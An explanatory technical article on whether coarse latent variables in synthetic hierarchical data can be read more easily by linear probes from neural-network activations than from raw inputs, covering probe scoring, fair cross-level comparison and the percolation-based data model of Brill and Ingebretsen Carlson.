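# Are coarse latent variables easier to read linearly from a neural network's activations than from its raw inputs?

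## What is being compared, and what counts as coarse?

A neural network turns each input into a series of vectors, one per layer, and computes its output from the last one. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these vectors represent. This is easier when they know exactly how the data was generated, so some write programs that randomly draw hidden quantities, generate inputs from them and record both. The hidden quantities are called *latent variables*, or latents. In many of these programs, the latents form a tree, with broad ones near the root and narrow ones near the leaves, on the theory that natural data has a similar structure. Researchers can then test whether the broad latents are easier to recover from the network's vectors than from the input itself, using only a weighted sum of a vector's entries.

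### Two kinds of tree

Suppose a program generates records that each describe one animal. It starts at *animal*, picks *bird* rather than *fish*, then *sparrow* rather than *penguin*, and finally draws the measurements of one particular sparrow. Every record belongs to a single branch, and every latent marks out a set of records, such as all the birds or all the sparrows. This structure is a *taxonomic hierarchy*. Its latents can carry numbers as well as names, such as a weight offset that all birds share and a further one for sparrows. *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability* (Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson, 2026) uses numerical latents of this sort.

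A program that generates sentences, by contrast, expands *sentence* into a noun phrase and a verb phrase, and the noun phrase into the words "the" and "sparrow". The whole tree generates a single input, and each latent generates a stretch of that input. This is a *compositional hierarchy*, because a noun phrase is a part of a sentence, not a kind of sentence. In Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson's comparison, a taxonomic tree relates samples by set inclusion (a sparrow IS-A bird), while a compositional tree relates the features inside a sample as wholes and parts (a sentence HAS-A noun phrase). The Random Hierarchy Model, a family of artificial grammars with randomly drawn rules, is compositional.

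A latent is *coarse* if it is near the root and *fine* if it is near the leaves. Its *level* is its distance from the root, which is level 0. Coarseness means something different in each tree. *Bird* is coarse because it applies to many records, even if it affects only a few measurements of each. Whether a sentence is a question or a statement is coarse because it affects the whole sentence, even though it can change from one sentence to the next. Neither kind of coarseness guarantees that a latent is easy to recover. In a single taxonomy, the root is the same for every record, so there is nothing to predict until level 1.

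Papers in this literature count the "depth" of a latent variable from different ends of the tree. Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson count from the root, so their deep latents are the fine ones. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, mostly count up from the tokens (the words or symbols of the input), which makes their deep latents coarse. For example, a variable at depth 4 in their five-step tree is at level 1. Neither usage refers to the depth of a layer in the network.

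Nobody knows the true tree behind ordinary text, so researchers build artificial ones. Cagnetta and Acevedo can check their synthetic sentences against all 63 nodes of a known tree, 32 of which are tokens. For real text they use the features of sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a vector into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. They describe these features as an imperfect proxy for latents. Known latents also help to test sparse autoencoders. When researchers enlarge one, a broad feature often splits into several narrow ones, and with a known tree they could check whether the split follows one of its branches.

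### The linear probe

The *raw input* is the vector the network receives before any learned layer. For an image, it is the list of pixel values. For text, it is a *one-hot* encoding, in which each token becomes a row of zeros with a single 1 in that token's vocabulary slot. The *activations* are the vector of values in a hidden layer for a given input. A *linear probe* is a linear regression or classifier trained to predict a latent from either vector, with the network's weights frozen.

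For $N$ examples, write $v_i$ for the vector and $z_i$ for the true value of the latent. The probe's weights $w$ and constant $b$ are the ones that minimise the squared error

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z_i - w^\top v_i - b\right)^2 .$$

If $V$ is the matrix whose rows are the vectors $v_i$, each with a 1 added at the end, the solution is

$$\begin{pmatrix}\hat w\\ \hat b\end{pmatrix} = (V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top z .$$

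The inverse does not exist for one-hot text, since the entries at each position always add up to one. A small penalty on large weights fixes that. The usual score is the *coefficient of determination*,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (z_i-\hat z_i)^2}{\sum_i (z_i-\bar z)^2},$$

where $\hat z_i$ is the probe's prediction, $\bar z$ is the mean of the latent, and the sums run over examples that the researcher held back from the fit. A perfect probe scores 1. A constant guess at the mean scores 0, and a probe that does worse than that on the held-back examples scores below 0. A latent is *linearly decodable* if the probe beats the constant guess. When the latent is a category, the probe is a linear classifier and the score is usually accuracy. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026), for instance, uses such classifiers to look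 for three hidden nodes of a grammar tree in the layers of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

The method goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who fitted a separate linear classifier, or probe, at every layer of several image networks, leaving the networks unchanged. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes, the probe's error was 99% at the input, 94% after the first block of layers they list and 31% after the last. These figures may overstate the improvement on the input. To keep the ResNet-50 probes small, Alain and Bengio pooled each channel of a layer into a single number. If they pooled the input the same way, its probe received three numbers, one per colour, against 2,048 at the last block. The input result hardly mattered for their purpose, which was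 to compare layers with one another, but it matters a great deal for measuring what the network has added.

### Information and linear access

It is tempting to say that a network whose activations give a better score has found more information about the latent. It can't have. The network computes its activations from the input by a fixed function, $h = g(x)$, so anyone who can predict $z$ from $h$ can predict it equally well from $x$, by computing $g$ first. Information theorists call this the *data processing inequality*:

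$$I(h;z) \le I(x;z),$$

where the mutual information $I$ is the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Alain and Bengio illustrate the point with a photograph of a lion next to a printout of an image file's bytes. The printout holds more information, but a person on the savannah would rather have the photograph.

Does that make probing pointless? *Conditional probing* (2021) takes up an earlier argument to that effect, which treated a probe as an estimate of mutual information and noted that a sentence always has at least as much of it as any representation of the sentence. The paper accepts the inequality and rejects the premise: mutual information was never what a probe should estimate. This seems right, and there is a precise quantity to put in its place. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*,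 define the information in a vector relative to a restricted family of readers, as the drop in the best prediction loss that the family can achieve once it sees the vector. Take readers who predict $z$ with a bell curve of fixed width centred on a linear function of the vector. Their loss is the squared error plus a constant. Without the vector the best they can do is guess the mean, at a loss of $\mathrm{Var}(z)$. With it, their loss is the probe's mean squared error. The difference is

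$$\mathrm{Var}(z) - \mathrm{MSE} = R^2\cdot \mathrm{Var}(z).$$

So $R^2$ does measure information, specifically the information that can be extracted with weighted sums. Unlike Shannon information, it can increase through computation. Xu and colleagues give the example of decryption. With unlimited computation, an encrypted message and its plain text can each be worked out from the other, but an ordinary reader can use only the plain text.

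In the smallest example, the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are bits set by independent fair coin flips, and the latent $z$ is their *exclusive-or*, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The hidden layer has two units, $h_1 = \max(0,\,x_1+x_2)$ and $h_2 = \max(0,\,x_1+x_2-1)$.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $z$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_1 - 2h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
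| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The average of $z$ is one half whether $x_1$ is 0 or 1, and the same is true for $x_2$. Least squares on the raw inputs therefore gives both bits a weight of zero, sets $b$ to one half and has an $R^2$ of exactly 0. On the hidden layer, the weights 1 and −2 reproduce $z$ in every row, so $R^2$ is 1. The two input bits already determine $z$, and the hidden layer loses some of their information, since it no longer distinguishes (0, 1) from (1, 0). *Breaking Through*, a chapter of a university course on neural networks, describes this transformation as a change of coordinates that makes inseparable classes separable.

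Without the nonlinearity $\max(0,\cdot)$, a layer would compute $h = Ax + c$, and any weighted sum of its outputs would be a weighted sum of the original bits plus a constant. Given enough data, then, a linear probe on activations can beat one on the raw input only if the network has done something nonlinear in between. A probe may also score well on activations simply because the latent was already linearly readable from the input. For example, a latent equal to $x_1$ would score 1 on the raw bits. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) finds a similar case in real data, where several properties of galaxies are linearly decodable from the model's token embedding, an approximately linear encoding of its inputs, before the first transformer block.

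This is also the reason to insist on linear probes. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) fits two kinds of probe to every layer, a linear map with a constant and a small network with one hidden layer of 128 units. The small network could compute exclusive-or from the raw bits itself, so its score would be weak evidence of whether the model under study had done so.

Whether a latent can be read linearly also depends on how the researcher encodes it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Probes reached only 62–75% accuracy at identifying whether a disc was black or white, but 99% at identifying whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Given whose turn it is, either label can be computed from the other with an exclusive-or. Lee and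 colleagues therefore define linear representation only for a specified model, location in the model, feature and data distribution, with a stated tolerance for error. A claim that a network "represents coarse latents linearly" is incomplete unless it specifies all of these.

### Three questions in one

Write $X_k$ for the $R^2$ of a probe on the raw input at level $k$ of the tree, and $A_k$ for the $R^2$ of a probe on the activations. People who ask whether coarse latents are easier to read from a network may mean any of these:

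- Are the activations better than the input at a given level? This asks whether $A_k > X_k$. The difference $A_k - X_k$ is the *gain over the input*.
- Within one space, are coarse levels easier than fine ones? This compares $A_{\text{coarse}}$ with $A_{\text{fine}}$, or $X_{\text{coarse}}$ with $X_{\text{fine}}$.
- Is the gain over the input larger for coarse levels? This compares $A_{\text{coarse}} - X_{\text{coarse}}$ with $A_{\text{fine}} - X_{\text{fine}}$.

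The answers can come apart, as some invented scores show.

| Case | Coarse, input | Coarse, activations | Fine, input | Fine, activations | Coarse gain | Fine gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

In every case, both latents are easier to read from the activations than from the input, so reporting only that result would not distinguish the cases. In case A, the coarse latent is easier to read in both spaces, but the network improves its score only a little and improves the fine latent's score much more. A plot of the activation scores alone would wrongly suggest that the network specialises in coarse structure. In case B, the fine latent is easier to read in both spaces, but the network improves the coarse latent's score far more. In case C, the fine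 latent is easier to read from the input, and the coarse latent is easier to read from the activations.

Some algebra ties the comparisons together:

$$(A_{\text{coarse}} - X_{\text{coarse}}) - (A_{\text{fine}} - X_{\text{fine}}) = (A_{\text{coarse}} - A_{\text{fine}}) - (X_{\text{coarse}} - X_{\text{fine}}).$$

The gain from input to activations is larger for coarse latents exactly when their lead over fine latents is larger in the activations than in the input, so checking this requires the input scores.

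Which case to expect depends on the data. Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson suggest that coarse latents in their taxonomic data may be easier to decode from the geometry of the inputs because less nonlinear computation is needed. This compares levels within the input space, and it points towards case A. A grammar can have the opposite effect. A linear probe on one-hot text can only assign a number to each token at each position and add the numbers up, so if a coarse symbol depends on how the tokens combine, the probe may do no better than it did with the two bits.

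## How can probe scores be compared fairly across levels?

The invented scores above share a scale on which 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect. Real scores from different levels often don't, because the number of possible values, their frequencies, the variance of the target and the number of examples per latent can all change between levels, and each affects the score. If nine in ten of the animal records describe birds and the rest describe fish, a probe can be right 90% of the time at level 1 by always answering "bird". A few levels down, there may be 16 kinds of animal, with far fewer records of each. Some grammars avoid part of the problem by keeping the number of possible values fixed. Cagnetta and Acevedo use 32 symbols at every level of their tree.

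### Guessing and perfection

Suppose one probe tells birds from fish with 92% accuracy, and another picks the right kind out of 16 equally common ones with 60% accuracy. If $a$ is the probe's accuracy and $g$ is the accuracy of the best constant guess, the fraction of the gap between guessing and perfection that the probe closes is

$$\frac{a-g}{1-g}.$$

For the birds and fish this is $(0.92-0.90)/(1-0.90)=0.20$. For the 16 kinds it is $(0.60-0.0625)/(1-0.0625)\approx 0.57$, so the probe with the lower accuracy has done much better.

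Researchers can also even out the base rates by sampling. In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) did this for engineering sketches, which they gave to language models as text. One probe predicts which of eight relations, such as parallel or tangent, holds between two parts of a sketch. Another predicts whether the whole sketch has too few constraints, too many or just enough. They drew up to 15,000 examples of each relation and up to 12,000 of each constraint status, and scored the probes by macro-F1, an average that weights every class equally. The drawback of rebalancing is that the scores describe the balanced sample rather than the data as it naturally occurs.

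Even with balanced classes, the score expected by chance can differ between levels, and the answer here depends on how we correct for this. The first three rows below are from Liang and colleagues, with Llama-3.1-8B as the network and the sketch's numerical parameters as the raw input. The last three are calculated from those.

| | Relation between two parts | Status of whole sketch |
|---|---|---|
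| Chance | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| Linear probe, raw input | 0.372 | 0.384 |
| Linear probe, activations | 0.717 | 0.728 |
| Gain over the input | 0.345 | 0.344 |
| Gain ÷ (1 − chance) | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Gain ÷ (1 − raw-input score) | 0.55 | 0.56 |

The plain gains are equal. Once each gain is divided by the distance from chance to perfection, the coarse property gains clearly more. Divided by what the input probe left undone, the gains are nearly equal again. (Liang and colleagues apply the chance correction to a different gain, over an untrained copy of the network.)

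Dividing by the distance from chance seems the better default. It puts the input and activation scores on one scale before subtracting, so the algebra relating the three comparisons still holds. Dividing by the remaining error instead measures what share of the input probe's error the network removed. In case A of the invented scores, the fine latent's gain was four times the coarse latent's, but the network removed half of the remaining error for each. A plot of activation error divided by input error, which Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson use, would therefore show the same value for both latents.

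### Squared error and the variance of the target

For numerical latents, $R^2$ already corrects for guessing, since it divides the squared error by the target's variance. The mean squared error (MSE) alone does not. Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson draw the value of every latent from a normal distribution with variance 1, which might suggest that their errors are comparable across levels without any division. They aren't quite. In a taxonomic tree all the points under a latent share its one value, so a level with few latents has few distinct values. If latent $j$ holds a fraction $q_j$ of the points and has value $z_j$, the expected variance of the target across the level is

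$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j q_j z_j^2-\Big(\sum_j q_j z_j\Big)^2\Big]=1-\sum_j q_j^2 ,$$

which is the probability that two randomly drawn points belong to different latents. With two latents that split the points 90 to 10, it is 0.18. With 64 equal latents it is 0.98. At those variances, an MSE of 0.15 means an $R^2$ of 0.17 at the coarse level and 0.85 at the fine one.

The extreme case is the root of a single tree, which has the same value in every example, so the constant $b$ alone predicts it perfectly. The MSE is zero on both the raw input and the activations, and the root would look like the best-decoded latent in a plot of MSE. $R^2$ is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero. The researcher should leave the root out, or generate many trees so that its value varies between them.

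A categorical latent can have an $R^2$ too. Cagnetta and Acevedo encode the latent $Z$ as a one-hot vector and measure how much of that vector's variance a linear probe recovers:

$$R_Z^2=\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\left(C_Z^\top\Sigma_\phi^{+}C_Z\right)}{\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_Z}.$$

Here $C_Z$ is the covariance between the activations and the latent, $\Sigma_\phi^{+}$ is the (pseudo-)inverse of the activations' covariance, and $\Sigma_Z$ is the latent's covariance. The denominator equals $1-\sum_a p_a^2$, where $p_a$ is the frequency of value $a$, so dividing by it adjusts the score for both the number of classes and the base rate.

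Neither correction removes the effect of correlations between levels. Cagnetta and Acevedo find that a parent has an $R^2$ of 11–23% wherever the activations encode its children, because parent and children are correlated. A low but positive score at one level may therefore only show that the activations encode the level below. To separate the two, they reverse the regression and predict the activations from all the nodes of the tree at once. A parent's score then reflects only the variation in the activations that the other nodes can't explain.

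### Pooled scores and scores within a latent

A level of a taxonomic tree usually contains many latents. A probe fit to one latent alone would be useless because its target would be constant, so researchers fit a single probe to all the points at that level. They can then pool the errors over all held-out points, or compute the error within each latent and report a summary such as the median across latents.

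The pooled MSE and the median latent's MSE can differ a lot when latents have unequal sizes. Suppose one latent has 91% of the points and an MSE of 0.02, while nine others have 1% each and an MSE of 1, the score a probe would get by always predicting 0. The pooled MSE is about 0.11, but the median latent's MSE is 1. Because the pooled MSE describes a typical point rather than a typical latent, a claim about "latents at this level" needs the median or, better, a plot of error against latent size.

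Even with scoring within latents, the probe can do well merely by telling latents apart. The values are random numbers attached to groups of points. If each group sits in a tight cluster, the probe can act as a lookup table that assigns each cluster its number. A probe with $d$ weights and a constant can match any values for up to $d+1$ clusters, unless their centres happen to line up in a special way, such as three on one line. In a perfectly balanced binary tree, level $k$ has $2^k$ latents. A vector with 100 entries, the size of Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson's input, could then serve as a lookup table down to level 6, which has 64 latents. A vector with 256 entries, the width of the smaller of their two networks, could do so down to level 8. Their trees are not balanced, so the exact levels don't carry over, but coarse levels are still easier to memorise and wider vectors still allow more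 memorising.

One remedy is to hold out whole latents, fitting the probe on some of the latents at a level and testing it on the others, whose values it cannot have memorised. If the values are independent of where the clusters lie, the raw-input probe should do no better than guessing. A positive score on the activations would mean that the network arranges the values of different latents along a shared direction, which is a much stronger finding than showing that it separates the latents. Probing studies of other kinds of data already split by group for similar reasons. Liang and colleagues keep all pairs from one sketch on the same side of the split, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, groups its test folds by question.

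Each latent in a compositional tree varies across inputs, so it can have its own probe and score. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* reports accuracy separately for each of its three hidden nodes.

### Matching the two probes

The raw input and the activations rarely have the same number of entries. In the percolation study it is 100 against 256 or 512. Extra entries let a probe fit more, but they also add estimation noise. For normally distributed vectors and $n$ training examples, ordinary least squares has a held-out error larger than that of the best linear predictor by a factor of about

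$$1+\frac{d}{n-d-1}.$$

Estimating a linear probe's weights from 1,000 examples adds 11% to its error if the vector it reads has 100 entries, and 105% if it has 512. With 100,000 examples, the increase is about half a percent or less in both cases. A wide activation vector may therefore look worse than the input at a level with few examples and better at a level with many, even if its quality is the same at both. The simplest protection is to use the same, sufficiently large set of data points at every level.

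One option is to shrink the activations to the size of the input. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* reduces vectors of 10,752 entries to their 128 principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most, and keeps 52.7% of the variance. This makes the probe manageable, but it may discard the directions that carry a latent. In Cagnetta and Acevedo's tree, for example, a probe reads a level-2 variable almost perfectly from one layer, although the variable accounts for at most about 10% of that layer's variance.

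The number of entries in a vector can also mislead. In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) fitted linear decoders that reconstruct a layer's input from its output. Four layers of ResNet-50 each have 1,152 input dimensions and 128 output dimensions, but the $R^2$ of the reconstruction ranges from 0.38 to 0.85. The layer with the highest score had the inputs that varied in the fewest directions. Two vectors with the same number of entries can therefore give a probe very different numbers of directions to use, so it is worth reporting how many principal components each one uses.

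Scaling matters as soon as the probe has a penalty on large weights. With a single centred entry of variance $s^2$ and a penalty $\alpha$ on the squared weight, the penalty multiplies the least-squares weight by

$$\frac{n s^2}{n s^2+\alpha}.$$

For $n=1000$ and $\alpha=1$, ridge regression multiplies the coefficient along a principal direction by 0.999 if the variance in that direction is 1, but by 0.5 if the variance is 0.001. The same penalty can therefore have a negligible effect on one vector and a large effect on another. *LAWFUL* (2026), which probes a network for how fast a marker moves towards or away from a radar, applies $\alpha=1$ to vectors of 32, 128 and 256 entries. This treats the vectors equally only if their entries have similar scales. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) standardises the activations before fitting each layer's probe,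 which removes differences in scale. The best penalty still depends on dimension and sample size, so a fair comparison tunes it separately for each vector and level, by the same procedure and on data kept apart from the final test.

Probes at every level should use the same examples. Spiridonov and colleagues give every version of a layer the same inputs, but still treat score differences below about 0.01 as too small to interpret, because changing the decoder can shift them by that much.

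### The choice of input encoding

A one-hot encoding of text can have one slot per token value at each position, or one slot per possible group of tokens. This choice alone can move the raw-input score from 0 to 1, with no network involved. In the exclusive-or example, a linear probe scores 0 when the two bits are encoded separately. If they are encoded as a pair, with one slot each for (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), a probe with weights 0, 1, 1 and 0 predicts the exclusive-or perfectly.

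The same thing happens in the Random Hierarchy Model. In Cagnetta and Acevedo's version, each of 32 symbols can produce eight different pairs, and a pair determines its parent. But the parent is not a sum of separate functions of the two tokens, so a probe on single tokens can't fully recover it. A given first token occurs in about eight of the 256 rules, so knowing it narrows the parent from 32 candidates to about eight. By the $R^2$ defined above, one token gives roughly 10% and two give about twice that, which agrees with the 11–23% that leaks from children to parent. If whole pairs are one-hot encoded, the probe gives each of the 256 pairs its own weight and the parent's $R^2$ is exactly 1.

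Pair encoding has precedent in theoretical work. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023), a paper on the Random Hierarchy Model, uses it to simplify an analysis of how a two-layer network learns the lowest rules. It represents a group of $s$ tokens from a vocabulary of $v$ as a one-hot vector with $v^s$ entries. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) does the same. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) starts from single tokens but notes that equivalent vectors for whole groups are easy to obtain. This encoding is sensible for a theory of learning, but as a probing baseline it makes the lowest latents linearly readable from the input, while the higher ones still have to be computed. The gain over the input therefore falls to zero at the finest hidden level and looks concentrated in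 the coarse ones.

As a general rule, the baseline probe should use the vector that the network actually receives, before any processing that might make the latents easier to read linearly. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, for example, the earliest vector probed is an embedding that comes after separate encoders for each type of data, so a gain measured from there leaves out whatever those encoders contributed. When the network receives single tokens, single tokens are the natural baseline. Giving every possible sentence its own slot in the input vector would make every latent at every level linear in the input, but the probe would be useless on new sentences because it would never have fitted a weight for their slots.

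### Picking the best layer

At each level, the input gets one score but a network gets one per layer, and papers often report the highest. This favours the activations even if no layer is better than the input. If 18 layers are equally good and their measured scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, the highest measured score will on average exceed the true score by 0.018. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the bias is usually smaller in practice, but it still favours the activations. Choosing the layer on one set of examples and scoring it on another removes this bias.

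Probe scores for different latents may also peak in different layers. If the researcher picks the best layer for the fine latents and scores the coarse ones there, the coarse latents are at a disadvantage. Liang and colleagues choose the layer where the model's activations best reveal relations between parts, then score the status of the whole sketch at that layer. They acknowledge that their confidence intervals do not include the uncertainty from this choice. Plotting the scores for every level at every layer avoids the problem and takes little extra work, since the researcher has to fit those probes anyway to find the best layer.

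### What to report

Beyond what Lee and colleagues require of any claim about linear representation, a reader who wants to check a comparison across levels needs:

- for each level, the number of latents, the values they can take, the frequencies or variance of those values, and the number of examples per latent;
- the score of a constant guess, and whether the probe's score is pooled or computed within latents;
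- the exact encoding of the raw input, and the dimension of both vectors;
- the scaling, the penalty and how the researcher chose it;
- how the data was split, and whether the test set contains latents that the probe never saw;
- the raw-input score and every layer's score at every level, with the rule for choosing a layer if the text singles one out;
- the same scores for an untrained network and for shuffled targets.

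## What did probing a tree of known latents find at each depth?

Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson probed 41 levels of a taxonomic tree, from the root down to level 200. Linear probes made smaller errors on the network's activations than on the raw input, and this advantage shrank as the latents got larger. This looks like case A of the invented scores, where coarse latents are already fairly easy to read from the input and the network mostly helps with the fine ones. But the tree has some odd properties that make this interpretation less secure. In particular, a latent at level 200 can still contain most of the points in the dataset.

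### From percolation to random trees

Percolation theory, a branch of physics, studies clusters on a randomly filled grid. Each site holds a point with probability $p$, and neighbouring points belong to the same cluster. All the clusters are small when $p$ is small, while a single cluster covers most of the grid when $p$ is large. At the critical value in between, clusters come in all sizes, and on grids with at least six dimensions the number of clusters of size $s$ falls off as $s^{-5/2}$.

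In *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice*, Brill (2024) treats every possible input to a learning system as a site on such a grid. He connects two neighbouring inputs if the same rule gives the right output for both. He argues for filling the grid at random on two grounds. The first is that a realistic task is really many tasks, since a language model might write Python, compose poetry or play chess. The second is that the input format is unrelated to the structure of the world behind the data, so its statistics might as well be random. He predicts that networks trained on such data learn "context features", which identify an input's cluster, then its subcluster, and so on down. He suggests that the way broad features split in larger sparse autoencoders may reflect such a hierarchy.

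The second premise is doubtful for photographs, where neighbouring pixels usually show the same object. Brill counts such regularities as low-level input processing and sets them aside. That is reasonable for a theory of what networks learn about the world, but it means the model leaves out one of the main ways raw inputs could be informative.

In high dimensions, clusters almost never contain loops, so the network of connected points in a cluster is almost always a tree in the graph theorist's sense, with exactly one path between any two points. We call this network the cluster's *graph* to distinguish it from the latent tree, which records how the algorithm assembled that graph.

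Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson first draw the cluster sizes, by adding points one at a time. Each new point starts its own cluster with probability 1/3. Otherwise it joins an existing cluster, with a chance proportional to the cluster's size. If the probability of starting a cluster is $c$, the sizes follow a power law with exponent $(2-c)/(1-c)$, so 1/3 is the value that gives 5/2. In a large dataset, the number of clusters with more than $s$ points is then about

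$$\frac{\sqrt{\pi}}{4}\,s^{-3/2}$$

times the number of points.

### Merging six points

The next step builds a cluster's graph and its latents together. Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson call their algorithm the *cyclic coalescent*. It arranges the points in random order around a circle, with each point as its own block, and then repeats the following step until one block is left:

- draw a point at random from the whole cluster;
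- go to the next block around the circle and draw a random point from it;
- connect the two points with an edge and merge their blocks;
- record the merged block as a new latent, the parent of the two blocks that went into it.

In one possible run, six points start in the order C, F, A, E, B, D around a circle, so C comes after D.

| Step | First point | Next block | Second point | New latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
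| 1 | A | E | E | L1 = {A, E} |
| 2 | E | B | B | L2 = {A, B, E} |
| 3 | D | C | C | L3 = {C, D} |
| 4 | A | {C, D} | C | L4 = {A, B, C, D, E} |
| 5 | E | F | F | L5 = {A, B, C, D, E, F} |

The graph has five edges: A–E, E–B, D–C, A–C and E–F. The last merge made L5, the coarsest latent, which is the root of the latent tree at level 0. L5 splits into L4 and the point F at level 1. L4 splits into L2 and L3 at level 2, and L2 splits into L1 and the point B at level 3.

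Why use a circle? The aim is for every possible graph to be equally likely, and for the merges to happen with the right probabilities. Suppose $k$ blocks remain, and blocks $i$ and $j$ contain $n_i$ and $n_j$ of the $n$ points. The first point falls in block $i$ with probability $n_i/n$, and block $j$ comes next with probability $1/(k-1)$, because the order is random. The two can also swap roles. The chance that they merge is therefore

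$$\frac{n_i}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{k-1}+\frac{n_j}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{k-1}=\frac{n_i+n_j}{n(k-1)}.$$

Mathematicians call a process with this merging rule *additive coalescence*. Jim Pitman proved that, run backwards, it is the same as taking a uniformly random tree and deleting its edges in random order. So although the algorithm builds the latents from the bottom up, they have the same distribution as if it had cut a random tree at a random edge, then cut each piece the same way until only single points were left.

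Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson tested the algorithm on clusters of this size. Six labelled points have $6^4 = 1296$ possible trees, and 500,000 runs produced each tree about equally often. The algorithm takes only about 60% longer than a simple program that inserts random edges and builds no latents. According to PIRAMID, the research division where Brill leads the work on data models, the team's previous code only approximated percolation clusters, by attaching points to a growing graph.

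### Positions and targets

So far the points have no coordinates. The algorithm assigns them with a *branching random walk*, which starts at one point in each cluster and moves out along the edges, giving each new point the position of its neighbour plus a random step. *Investigating Neural Scaling Laws Emerging from Deep Data Structure* describes an earlier project, mentored by Brill, that drew each coordinate of the step from a normal distribution with variance $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, so that the expected squared length of a step is 1. The 2026 version also draws its starting point and step directions by following the latent tree, so that a cluster keeps its shape when the algorithm generates it at a finer resolution.

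In 100 dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.1. By Pythagoras, the squared lengths of the steps along a path therefore roughly add up, so points $m$ edges apart are about $\sqrt{m}$ units apart. In the six-point cluster, the path from D to B goes through C, A and E, so it has four edges and the expected squared distance is 4. In a random graph of 200,000 points, two points are on average about 560 edges apart, and so roughly 24 units apart, while direct neighbours are 1 unit apart.

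The number of points within $m$ edges of a given point grows roughly as $m^2$, so the number within a distance $r$ grows roughly as $r^4$. The clusters therefore have fractal dimension 4, regardless of the dimension of the surrounding space. The earlier project tested this by predicting a numerical target from the nearest known point. If the dimension is 4, the error should scale as the number of known points to the power −0.5. The measured exponent was −0.49.

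Finally, each latent gets a value $z_i$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The network has to predict a normalised sum of the values along a point's path from the root:

$$y_x=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+d_x}}\sum_{i=0}^{d_x} z_i^{(x)},$$

where $d_x$ is the point's own level in the tree. As the formula is written, the last term belongs to the point itself. The target for F is thus the root's value plus F's own, divided by $\sqrt2$. The target for A has five terms, from L5, L4, L2, L1 and A itself, divided by $\sqrt5$.

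Real paths are much longer. In a cluster of $s$ points, the average point is at level $\sqrt{\pi s/2}$, or about 560 for 200,000 points. A single latent therefore accounts for only about 0.2% of the squared target of a typical point, on average. Since a latent matters to the training loss only through the points it contains, Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson rank latents by a *figure of merit*,

$$\mathrm{FOM}=\frac{s_{\text{latent}}}{\sqrt{s_{\text{cluster}}}}.$$

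Within a single cluster this is just the latent's size divided by a constant.

### The networks and the probes

The *one-cluster* dataset is a single cluster of 200,000 points. The *multi-cluster* dataset started with 2 million points, but Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson dropped every cluster with fewer than 500 so that each remaining cluster had enough points for training and validation. The formula for cluster sizes implies that only about 80 clusters should remain, containing roughly 6% of the points in total. The paper describes the filter as post-processing, which suggests that the 2 million counts points before filtering. If so, the multi-cluster network learned from fewer points than the one-cluster network.

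Each network is a residual multilayer perceptron, a design that resembles the feed-forward part of a transformer. A linear layer turns the 100 input coordinates into a vector with 256 entries for the one-cluster data, or 512 for the multi-cluster data. This vector is the *residual stream*. Three blocks then update it in turn by

$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}+W_2\max(0,\,W_1\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}_1)+\mathbf{b}_2 .$$

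The vector inside the maximum has four times as many entries as the stream. A final linear layer computes the prediction.

Both networks learned the task to about the practical limit, which Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson estimated by copying the target of each point's nearest neighbour in the full dataset.

| | One-cluster | Multi-cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression on raw input, $R^2$ | 0.51 | 0.39 |
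| Nearest neighbour, $R^2$ | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Network, $R^2$ | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Ridge regression on raw input, MSE | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Nearest neighbour, MSE | 0.024 | 0.13 |
| Network, MSE | 0.026 | 0.12 |

Ridge regression does much worse than the network, which Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson take as confirmation that the task is nonlinear. Ridge regression is also a linear probe on the raw input, the positions of the points, with the sum of all the latents as its target. In the one-cluster data, it recovers half of the variance without a network.

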